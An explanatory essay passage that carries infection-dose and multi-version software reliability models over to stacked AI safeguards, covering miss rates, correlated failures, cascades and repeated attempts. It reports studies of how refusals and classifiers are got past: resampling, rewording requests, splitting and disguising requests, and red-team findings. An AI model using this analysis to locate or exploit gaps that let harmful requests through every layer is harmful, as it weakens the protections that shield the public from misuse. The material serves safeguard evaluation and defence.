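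The jet also brings back the problem of very high doses. Henriques and colleagues consider a class with an infected teacher, where 15 pupils sit at a distance and four spend some time close by. If all the pupils wear close-fitting respirators, expected infections among the distant pupils fall from 7 to 1.4, but about three of the four nearby pupils still catch the disease if they are one metre away. A surgical mask on the teacher protects these four far better, with 0.65 expected infections, because it stops the jet at its source.

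### Some people emit far more than others

The basic formula uses one emission rate, but the rate differs enormously between infectious people. In the data that Henriques and colleagues use, fluid in an infected person's airways contains between 100 and 10 billion copies of viral genetic material per millilitre, and one standard deviation is a factor of about 60. Speaking also releases about 100 times as many infectious particles as quiet breathing.

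Let X be a person's emission relative to the average, so that X has a mean of 1 and the dose in a given room is XD. Somebody who shares the room with that person escapes infection with probability e^(−XD). To get the overall risk, we need the average of this quantity over all infectious people. A common choice for X is the gamma distribution, whose shape is set by a number k. The smaller k is, the more unequal the emissions are. Its density is

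g(x) = k^k × x^(k−1) × e^(−kx)/Γ(k)

where Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability equal to 1. Multiplying by e^(−xD) and integrating over x gives k^k/(k + D)^k, so the risk is

P = 1 − (1 + D/k)^(−k)

When k is very large, everyone emits nearly the same amount and the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−D). Setting k = 1/4 gives about the same spread on a logarithmic scale as the viral loads above, and it makes the arithmetic easy.

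In the example classroom, where the average dose is 0.375, masks plus ventilation cut the dose tenfold. If all emitters are identical, as the basic formula assumes, the risk falls from 31% to 3.7%, a factor of 8.5. With k = 1/4, it falls from 20% to 3.4%, a factor of about six. If average emission is ten times higher, the same measures cut the risk from 98% to 31% for identical emitters and from 50% to 20% for k = 1/4.

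The risk starts lower, as it did when half the infectious pupils emitted nothing. The measures also reduce it less, because much of it comes from a few people who emit so much that a tenth of the dose is still dangerous. Infections also cluster, so outbreaks are rarer but larger. With both measures in place, the expected number of infections among 24 pupils hardly changes (0.8 rather than 0.9), but the chance of at least one falls from 59% to 32%.

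Uninfected people also differ in how susceptible they are. *Risk assessment for airborne disease transmission by poly-pathogen aerosols* describes an established variant of the model in which each person has their own chance of being infected by a single pathogen. Averaging over those chances bends the curve in a similar way.

The dose reductions still multiply, because each measure removes the same fraction of a heavy emitter's quanta as of a light one's. Only the relationship between dose and risk has changed.

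### Particles that filters find hard to stop

Differences between particles are more serious, because they affect the dose itself. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of particles of one size and 50% of particles of another, and the air contains equal numbers of each. Out of 100 particles, 5 of the first size and 25 of the second get through, so the filter passes 30%.

A filter passes 10% of particles of an easy size and 50% of particles of a hard size. Of 100 particles, half of each size, it lets through 5 easy ones and 25 hard ones. If an identical second filter also passed 30% of what reached it, 9 particles would remain. Instead, 13 remain, because it passes 0.5 of the easy ones and 12.5 of the hard ones on average. The second filter passes 43% of what it receives because the first has already removed most of the particles that it is good at stopping. With a third filter, 6.3% of the original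 particles would get through, more than twice the 2.7% that multiplication predicts.

A different second filter could do much better. If it passes 30% of particles of every size, multiplication is exact and 9% get through both filters. If it passes 50% of the size that the first filter stops well and 10% of the other, 5% get through. All three versions of the second filter would pass 30% of particles when tested alone.

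Particle size seems to have only a modest effect on how well real masks filter. Rothamer and colleagues found that each mask's filtration varied only moderately over the sizes they tested, and considered a single average good enough for the model. Masks and air cleaners may also have different weaknesses. In the Swiss schools, Banholzer and colleagues found that masks were associated with a larger reduction in smaller particles, and air cleaners with a larger reduction in bigger ones. If that difference is real and not an accident of a small study, the pair should give slightly more protection than multiplying their separate effects would suggest.

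Gaps around the mask matter more. With the procedure mask that Rothamer and colleagues tested, 84% of particles reached the mouth, nearly all of them in air that had leaked around the edges. If someone added a second layer of the same material and left the gaps as they were, multiplying would predict that 71% of particles get through (0.84 × 0.84). The true figure would be about 83%, because air that leaks past one layer leaks past both. Closing the gaps would help. Coyle and colleagues list wearing a cloth mask over a medical one among the ways to improve fit, and report that it can cut exposure by up to 96%.

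### The independence that the model needs

The protection from masks and ventilation multiplies only if the particles that get through one measure are, on average, neither harder nor easier for the next to remove. This can hold even if a measure works better on some kinds of particles than on others. Each measure must also not change the conditions in which the other works. In Lindsley and colleagues' conference room, the masks did change those conditions, because they altered the path of the air.

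The condition concerns what happens to the particles, so infectious people can differ by any amount in how much they emit. The measures can also work on the same principle, so the effects of two identical masks multiply if all particles are equally likely to get through.

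## What would count as dose, filter and exposure for an AI model?

In the infection model, the pair of masks most resembles a stack of safeguards. Harmful requests correspond to quanta, and the safeguard layers to masks.

Let N be the number of harmful requests that people send, or attempts. In an any-block stack of three layers, the expected number of harmful answers, m (without a subscript), is N times the joint miss rate:

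m = N × m₁ × m₂|₁ × m₃|₁₂

If attempts succeed or fail independently and each has only a small chance of success, the number of harmful answers follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one is then

P = 1 − e^(−m)

| Infection model | AI model with safeguards |
|---|---|
| Quanta given off | Attempts, N |
| Infectious people, and time in the room | People who would misuse the model, and how long they have access |
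| Fraction that a mask lets through | Miss rate of a layer |
| Dose, D | Expected number of harmful answers, m |
| Infection | At least one harmful answer |

AI safeguards closely resemble masks, but ventilation has no good counterpart because quanta stay in the air until something removes them, while a safeguard stack processes each request once.

Suppose the three layers miss 10%, 20% and 10% of harmful requests when tested alone, and each misses the same share of the harmful requests that reach it when they are stacked. Out of 1,000 attempts, on average 100 get past the first layer, 20 past the second and 2 past the third, which gives 2 harmful answers. The chance of at least one is 86%. With a tenth as many attempts, the expected number falls to 0.2 and the chance to 18%. Cutting any one layer's miss rate tenfold would have the same effect as cutting the number of attempts tenfold.

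### What the formula takes for granted

The formula treats N as fixed. But unlike a particle stopped by a mask, a person whose request fails can try again, so better safeguards may lead to more attempts. Bans and identity checks, by contrast, reduce N.

It also treats attempts as independent, but whether they are depends on what people send. If somebody sends the same request 1,000 times, an input filter that always gives the same text the same score will stop all the copies or none. If the filter misses 10% of requests, there is a 90% chance that it stops them all. Otherwise, all the copies reach the other two layers. If those layers' results are independent for each copy and they still miss 20% and 10%, about 20 harmful answers get through. The expected number of harmful answers is 2, the same as for 1,000 unrelated requests, but the chance of at least one is 10% rather than 86%.

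Requests don't all need the same chance of success, however. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula. If request i has a chance pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When every pᵢ is small, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−m), with m equal to the sum of the chances.

### Small miss rates and large numbers

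At the example's joint miss rate of 0.2%, the expected number of harmful answers over 10,000 attempts is 20, and at least one is practically certain. A fourth layer that misses 10% would cut the expected number to 2, but the chance of at least one would still be 86%. The infection model shows the same saturation at high doses. To keep the chance of any harmful answer below 1% over a million attempts, a stack would need a joint miss rate of about one in 100 million.

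*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model would produce one harmful output a day on average, which is equivalent to a dose of one quantum. The chance of at least one harmful output is therefore 63% on a given day and 99.9% over a week.

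They also measured how well refusal training works when someone asks the same question repeatedly. They asked five small open models trained to refuse 313 harmful questions, without using a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each question, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

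These models are much weaker than the ones that companies protect with full stacks, and the test covered only one layer. But it shows why a safeguard's performance on single attempts poorly predicts its performance over thousands. The number of attempts also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer questions harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B after a few attempts, but more after about 1,000.

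### When catches multiply instead of misses

All of this assumes an any-block stack. In a strict escalation cascade, the system blocks a harmful request only if every stage flags it, so the stages' catch rates multiply. Two independent stages that each miss 10% of harmful requests together catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which gives the 19% miss rate. If the three layers in the example formed a cascade, they would catch 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of harmful requests, and 352 of 1,000 attempts would succeed instead of 2.

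Doctors face the same choice when they combine two tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call the two rules "believe the positive", where one positive result is enough for a diagnosis, and "believe the negative", where both must be positive. Their example is a stool test for bowel cancer that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 10% of people without cancer. If two rounds of the test were independent, believing the positive would detect 99% of cancers but alarm 19% of healthy people. Believing the negative would detect 81% and alarm only 1%. (In the real data, the second round found no cancer that the first had missed, but there was only one such patient.)

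The terms "parallel" and "serial" can be confusing here. *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection*, a study of dairy herds, uses "parallel" for the rule that one positive result is enough and "serial" for the rule that both tests must be positive. An any-block stack is "parallel" in this sense, even though a request passes through its layers one after another.

Developers use cascades to reduce false refusals and save compute. Suppose a thorough but compute-intensive classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A classifier that uses much less compute runs first, with a flagging threshold low enough to catch 99% of harmful requests, though it also flags 10% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the cascade catches 89% of harmful requests, one point less than the thorough classifier alone. It wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless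 requests instead of 1%, and the thorough classifier runs on only about a tenth of the traffic. In an any-block stack, the same two classifiers would catch 99.9% of harmful requests but refuse 11% of harmless ones, which few developers would accept.

HIV testing works in a similar way. According to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, people first get a highly sensitive test, and only those who test positive get a second, highly specific one, which can be more expensive because fewer people take it.

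The method is well established in computer vision, where it is used to find faces, which are rare among the regions of an image. In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, Viola and Jones calculate that ten stages that each keep 99% of faces keep about 90% overall. If each stage also keeps 30% of the regions without a face, only about six in a million of those pass all ten. They measure each stage on the regions that reach it, so the multiplication is exact even if the stages make related mistakes. They also note that the regions left for later stages are harder to classify than typical ones. The 38-stage detector in their *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* runs fewer than two stages per region on average, because the first few discard nearly everything. Harmful requests are also a small part of a model's traffic, so the saving in computation carries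 over.

Real systems mix the two arrangements. *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's system card for an AI agent released in 2025, describes one example. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether their content is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, the first stage caught 96% of biology-related content and the second caught 84% of dangerous content. Multiplying these gives about 80%, so the cascade would miss about 20% of dangerous biology content. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different test sets and the second set was deliberately hard, with examples that an earlier version had misclassified.

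The agent's refusal training and this cascade form an any-block arrangement, in which either can stop an unsafe answer. On difficult prompts from expert testers, the model gave an unsafe answer 12% of the time. The product rule would put the joint miss rate at 12% of 20%, or 2.4%. OpenAI writes that an attacker would need to get past the refusals and "all layers of system protection", but fooling the topic classifier is enough to get past the cascade. The attacker may have to fool it several times, since it scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final output.

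Some two-stage systems avoid this weakness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one in which a probe alone classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. The combination used the language model less than 10% of the time and still missed fewer harmful cases than the language model alone. A strict cascade with the same settings could not miss fewer, because it blocks only requests that the language model also flags. In this system, the probe can flag a request that the language model would have passed. Google DeepMind used these findings for the probes it now runs in production against cyberattack misuse.

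### A request is a single item

Even if the layers fail independently, they still differ from masks in an important way. If a million particles reach a mask that lets through 10%, very nearly 100,000 get through every time, and it hardly matters which ones. A single request either gets through or doesn't, so a 10% miss rate describes a collection of requests and doesn't identify which of them succeed.

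Suppose the stack always stops 998 of 1,000 different harmful requests and never stops the other two. The average miss rate is 0.2% and the expected number of harmful answers is 2, as before. But the chance of at least one harmful answer is 100%, and anyone who knows one of the two requests succeeds every time. A tester who tries 100 of the 1,000 requests at random has an 81% chance of picking neither of the two and reporting a miss rate of zero.

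Differences between real requests can be almost this extreme. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to bypass safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance with the most effective rewording. That gap is far larger than the difference between a good layer and a bad one.

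Jones and colleagues likewise find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest chance of success. They found that this highest chance grows in a regular way with the number of queries, so a small test can help predict it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But a tenfold error in m can be the difference between an 18% and an 86% chance of a harmful answer. The method also assumes that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that nobody adapts.

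### Which harm to count

The formula counts harmful answers, but the damage may not be proportional to their number. One complete answer might be enough, or a person might need many. The table uses the same joint miss rate of 0.2% and assumes that one person makes all the attempts and that the attempts are independent.

| What the person needs | Chance with 1,000 attempts | Chance with 10,000 attempts |
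|---|---|---|
| Any one harmful answer | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| Any ten harmful answers | 1 in 22,000 | 99.5% |
| Ten particular answers, with a tenth of the attempts spent on each | 1 in 26 million | 23% |

The same stack is nearly useless against somebody who makes 1,000 attempts and needs only one harmful answer, but extremely strong if that person needs ten. Most of that strength disappears if they make 10,000 attempts. If 1,000 people make one attempt each, there is still an 86% chance that at least one gets a harmful answer, but none of them gets ten.

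In OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons, an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, so the lower rows fit better. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from projects of this kind by multiplying the expected number of misuse attempts by the chance that one succeeds and by the damage if it does. It defines an attempt as a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, not a single request.

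Safeguards in their model slow the novice down. The novice makes the same requests in the same order as without safeguards, but has to spend extra hours getting each one answered, and some people give up. A layer can therefore reduce risk even if everyone who persists eventually gets past it, an effect the formula for m does not include. They concede that this argument is hard to make for threats where a few requests can cause significant harm. For those threats, the chance of at least one harmful answer is the better measure.

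If each answer does separate damage, as when criminals ask for fraudulent emails to send to different victims, the expected number of harmful answers, m, is more informative than the chance of at least one. Halving m from 20 to 10 hardly changes that chance, but it prevents half the harm.

Harmful answers also differ in quality. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. Somebody who gets past the safeguards this way may receive a worse answer than the unprotected model would have given.

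For this reason, they count an answer as harmful only if it meets at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions. Red-teamers testing an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, but only four of these could get harmful answers to all eight questions. The 13 amount to about one discovery per 53,000 attempts, but this isn't the classifiers' miss rate, because anyone who finds such an attack can use it again.

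## How much protection is lost when failures are correlated?

The three layers in the example stack have tested miss rates of 10%, 20% and 10%. If each layer keeps that rate on the requests that earlier layers missed, the stack lets through 0.2% of harmful requests. Suppose instead that the second layer misses half of the requests that got past the first, and the third misses half of those that got past both. The stack then lets through exactly 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, because each rate applies to what the earlier layers missed. The product rule would still give 0.2%, because it uses each layer's miss rate when tested alone.

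Testers understandably use those rates because few requests reach the later layers. If three layers each miss 10% and fail independently, a test with 1,000 harmful requests leaves only 100 for the second layer and ten for the third. Ten requests are too few to reliably distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 30% one. Testing every layer on all 1,000 gives a more precise estimate, but it measures how often each layer misses harmful requests overall, rather than how often it misses those that got past the earlier layers.

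### The correlation between two layers

For two layers, a single number can express how far their failures overlap. Give each request a score of 1 for a layer if it gets past that layer and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the correlation between the two layers' scores. The covariance of the scores is the joint miss rate minus m₁m₂, and the standard deviation of each layer's score is √(m(1 − m)), where m stands for that layer's miss rate. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

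joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this identity to stacked AI safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. The product rule holds only when the layers' failures are uncorrelated (r = 0). If each of two layers misses 10%, their joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09r, which rises from 1% at r = 0 to 10% at r = 1.

| Correlation, r | Joint miss rate | Second layer's miss rate on what got past the first |
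|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer still helps when failures are positively correlated, as long as it stops anything the first one missed. Even at r = 0.6, it stops about a third of what reaches it.

The same correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. If each layer misses a share m when tested alone and their failures have correlation r, the second misses m + r(1 − m) of what gets past the first, which is never less than r. For two layers that each miss 1%, the product rule predicts a joint miss rate of 0.01%. With r = 0.3, the rate is 0.31%, which is 31 times as high. For two layers that each miss 10%, the same correlation makes the joint rate only 3.7 times as high as predicted. At this correlation, the second layer will stop at most 70% of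 what the first misses, however much a developer improves both layers.

A reported correlation is hard to interpret without the miss rates. Suppose one layer misses 10% and the other 1%. The overlap is complete when the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses, so the joint miss rate is 1% and the weaker layer adds nothing. Putting these figures into the identity gives r = 0.30. For this pair 0.3 is the worst possible value, although two 10% layers with the same correlation still protect much better than one. In general, if m₂ is the smaller miss rate, r cannot exceed

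√(m₂(1 − m₁)/(m₁(1 − m₂)))

which equals 1 only when the miss rates are the same. There is a limit in the other direction too. Two 10% layers that never miss the same request have an r of only −0.11, because the joint miss rate can't fall below zero.

The identity also assumes that both layers receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that some safeguards alter the prompt before the next one receives it. A correlation measured on the unaltered prompts may then be wrong for the stack, much as masks changed the effect of air cleaners by altering the path of the air.

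### Requests that are hard for every layer

Two layers can fail together even if different teams build them and nothing connects them. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why this happens in N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

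The argument carries over to safeguards. Let d be the difficulty of a request, expressed as the chance that it gets past any one layer. Assume that, for any given request, the layers succeed or fail independently. Two layers then both miss it with probability d², and the joint miss rate is the average of d² over all requests. The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so

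joint miss rate = m² + Var(d)

where m, the average of d, is the miss rate that each layer shows alone. For n layers, the joint miss rate is the average of dⁿ. The product rule is right only if the variance is zero, which means that every request is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under the same condition. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The probability is higher because the coins share a condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

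The effect can be far larger with safeguards. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests get past each layer 70% of the time and the rest get past it 3.3% of the time, so each layer misses 10% when tested alone. The table shows what happens to 1,000 harmful requests sent through four such layers.

| After layer | Hard requests left | Other requests left | Total left | That layer's miss rate on what reached it | Total by the product rule |
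|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 49 | 1 | 50 | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 34 | 0.03 | 34 | 69% | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.001 | 24 | 70% | 0.1 |

Three layers miss 3.4% instead of 0.1%, and a fourth only brings this down to 2.4%. Hard requests make up 10% of the original traffic, 70% of what gets past the first layer and 98% of what gets past the second. The later layers therefore work almost entirely on requests they usually miss, just as the second of two identical filters received mostly the particles it was bad at catching. A developer would need 13 layers to reach the 0.1% that the product rule predicts for three. If each layer independently blocked 1% of harmless requests, the stack would refuse about 12% of them.

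The correlation between any two of these layers is 0.44, but that figure doesn't determine what a third layer adds. In a different set of requests, 4.7% might always get past every layer, while the rest get past each layer 5.6% of the time. Each layer would still miss 10%, and any two together would still miss 5%, so the correlation would again be 0.44. But three layers would miss 4.7%, compared with 3.4% in the first case, and ten layers would also miss 4.7%, compared with 0.3%. Adding layers can't reduce the joint miss rate below the share of requests that always get past all of them. Eckhardt and Lee likewise doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe failures whose probability varies with the input.

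They also warn against treating rare failures as independent, because the variance in difficulty across inputs matters, not the average. In one of their hypothetical examples, a program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000. About 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the versions to fail. A majority vote among five versions fails about 100 times less often than a single version. If failures were independent, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. An any-block stack is stronger than a vote because it fails only if all five layers fail. With the same spread of difficulty, that would happen about 8 times in 10 billion, which is more than two billion times as often as the product rule implies.

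Adding another program version to a vote can make the vote less reliable, because if more than half of all versions get a certain input wrong, a larger vote is more likely to get it wrong. But in an any-block stack, an additional layer can never raise the joint miss rate, provided it leaves the other layers unchanged.

The formula describes an average over all the programs that teams might have written. Two particular programs can happen to fail on entirely different inputs, and Eckhardt and Lee say this would not refute the model, just as two heads in a row would not prove a coin biased. A developer with two specific safeguards therefore has to measure their joint miss rate rather than calculate it from the formula.

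### Layers with different weak points

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an input that is hard for one version is hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to teams that have to use different methods. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which summarises the extension, the different methods could be programming languages or testing techniques, and an input that is difficult for one may be easy for another. Each request then has a separate difficulty for each layer, d₁ and d₂, and the joint miss rate becomes

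joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + Cov(d₁, d₂)

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to AI models that write code and AI models that check it. If a common factor raises the difficulty for both layers together, the covariance can't be negative. If requests that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than the product rule predicts.

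Two layers might each miss 70% of the requests in a hard tenth and 3.3% of the rest, with no overlap between their hard tenths. Of 1,000 requests, about 2.3 from each hard tenth would then get past both layers, along with 0.9 of the remaining 800. The joint miss rate would be 0.56%, compared with 1% if the failures were independent and 5% if both layers had the same hard tenth.

A weaker layer can therefore be the better one to add. Suppose a developer already has one of these layers and can add either of two others. The first misses only 5% of requests overall, but it misses 35% of the same difficult tenth and 1.7% of the rest. The second misses 20% of requests of every kind. Adding the first lowers the joint miss rate to 2.5%, and adding the second lowers it to 2%, even though the second misses four times as many requests when tested alone.

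Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute methods among versions for some systems that work as long as one version works, as an any-block stack does. They found no similarly simple rule for a majority vote among three. The first result is encouraging for safeguards, but one disguise may still fool two layers that inspect different things.

Ghanem suggests dividing the observed rate at which a pair of safeguards fail together by the rate expected if they failed independently. This ratio is 5 for the two layers with the same hard tenth of cases, and 0.56 for the two with different hard tenths. Because the ratio depends on both the pair and the mix of test cases, nobody can certify a single safeguard as "independent".

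### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could consult any reference book but were told not to discuss the project with each other.

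Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Every program got a different set so that the screening would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases, but this happened on 1,255. The expected number of cases with three or more failures was below one, but there were 704, including two in which eight programs failed.

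About half of the faults were shared by two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. Three points on a line can form either a zero angle or a straight angle, and more than one student overlooked one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every case where the second did. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Knight and Leveson also suggest that ordinary testing may catch unusual mistakes and miss common ones, because the people who design tests share the same misconceptions.

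Redundancy still helped considerably. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 0.004%, or about 17 times less often. The individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed about 600 times less often than a single program if the three programs had failed independently.

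The reply answered proponents of N-version programming, who had attacked the experiment for years. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students working casually, without a rigorous development process, on a problem too small to allow much variety. They also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. In their own study of six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

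Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults rather than cases in which programs failed together, and had never tested for independence. Programs with different faults can fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA studies that published failure rates, and that all of these experiments, including their critics', had used students.

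They were defending their own work, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* also rejected independence. For that study, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had meanwhile tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases. The objection about scale is stronger. Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the one problem they had used, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long.

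### The same experiment with AI programmers

In 2026 two teams repeated the test with programs written by AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used the original missile specification. The team combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 candidate programs, of which 48 passed the 200-case screening. On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. If the programs failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on 115 cases, but this happened on 429.

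Most of these failures came from one geometry problem. The program has to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the programming language didn't prevent the mistake. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

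Voting also helped in Ron and colleagues' study, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but mostly on its own, so the other two voters could correct it. But even a perfectly reliable third program cannot help if the other two get the same circle wrong. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. The rest failed on about 416 cases on average, nearly as many as the worst trio's 419.

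In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested code from twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts, and on tests of extreme inputs 72% did. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%.

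Their results give some support to choosing layers with different weak points. Rewording a model's instructions made almost no difference, but combining different models helped. The pair of models with the least similar failures achieved 59% of the possible improvement in votes among three and 69% in votes among five. However, failures that looked different could share a cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them came from the same underlying error.

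Nogueira and colleagues calculated their independent baseline as if all tests within a group were equally difficult, which they acknowledge is not quite true. Some of the correlation they measured may therefore come from some tests being harder than others, rather than from similarity between the programs. This matters for explaining why programs fail together, but the loss of protection is the same either way.

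None of the twelve models was among the strongest even when the study appeared, and a program that gets a circle wrong is very different from a filter that misses a request. The size of the effect in AI safeguards therefore has to be measured on the safeguards themselves. These experiments still show that separate authorship, different languages and low failure rates are not enough to make failures independent.

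### Repeating one request

Uneven difficulty across requests weakens a stack, but it can also protect against someone who keeps repeating the same request. If each attempt independently has a chance s of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For a given average s, this chance is lower on average when s varies between requests. Extra attempts add nothing when a request would have got through anyway, much as extra quanta have no effect on a person who is already infected, and they add little when a request almost never gets through.

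If a single layer misses 10% of requests and all requests are equally difficult, ten attempts at one of them succeed at least once 65% of the time. If a tenth of requests instead get through 70% of the time and the rest 3.3% of the time, ten attempts at a randomly chosen request succeed at least once only 36% of the time. Uneven difficulty therefore makes an attacker less likely to succeed at least once in repeated attempts at one layer, but more likely to get the same request past every layer of a stack.

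With three such layers, both effects are present. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen request ever gets through the whole stack.

| Attempts at the same request | All requests equally difficult | A tenth of requests much harder to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 13% |

On the first attempt, a harmful request is 34 times as likely to get through the stack with correlated failures as the one with independent failures. After about 100 attempts at each request, the two stacks have let through about the same share of requests at least once, and after 1,000 the correlated stack has let through far fewer. By then nearly all of the hard tenth have got through, while each of the other requests still has only about one chance in 27,000 per attempt. The expected number of harmful answers is always 34 times as high with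 correlated failures, but nearly all of them are repeated answers to the same tenth of requests.

Real failures vary this much in how often they recur. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a follow-up to the 1986 experiment. Researchers took inputs that had made a program fail, changed them slightly and ran the program again. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

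The benefit depends on the person being unable to switch to an easier request. Someone who wants one particular answer may be stuck with a request that the stack nearly always stops, but a person who would accept any request from the tenth that are hard to stop, and knows which those are, gets through within ten attempts 98.5% of the time.

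## Do safeguards miss the same requests when nobody is trying to defeat them?

Refusal training and a guard classifier form the simplest stack. A harmful request succeeds only if the classifier misses it and the model then answers it. Developers usually test a guard classifier on a fixed collection of harmful requests and report the share it catches, counting requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the share caught among the requests that the model answers. Developers need this rate to calculate the true joint miss rate. The study varied only the wording of the requests, and nobody in it was trying to get past the safeguards.

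### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared an indirect version of each that implies its aim, a direct version that states it plainly, and a blunt version that softens nothing. Language models wrote the missing versions and checked that all three were requests for the same thing. Two people reviewed a sample of 100; one agreed in 97 cases and the other in all 100. Karne then sent every version to Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted a version as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave the harmful help.

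The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. An indirect request might be milder, and the model would then be right to answer it, so Karne graded the answers against the original request. The model refused 344 requests in the blunt wording but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these (86%), two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

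Seven safeguards, which Karne calls monitors, checked the same requests. Four were guard classifiers that read only the text of the request: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Two were probes on Gemma's activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares the model's internal state with its average state on known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations.

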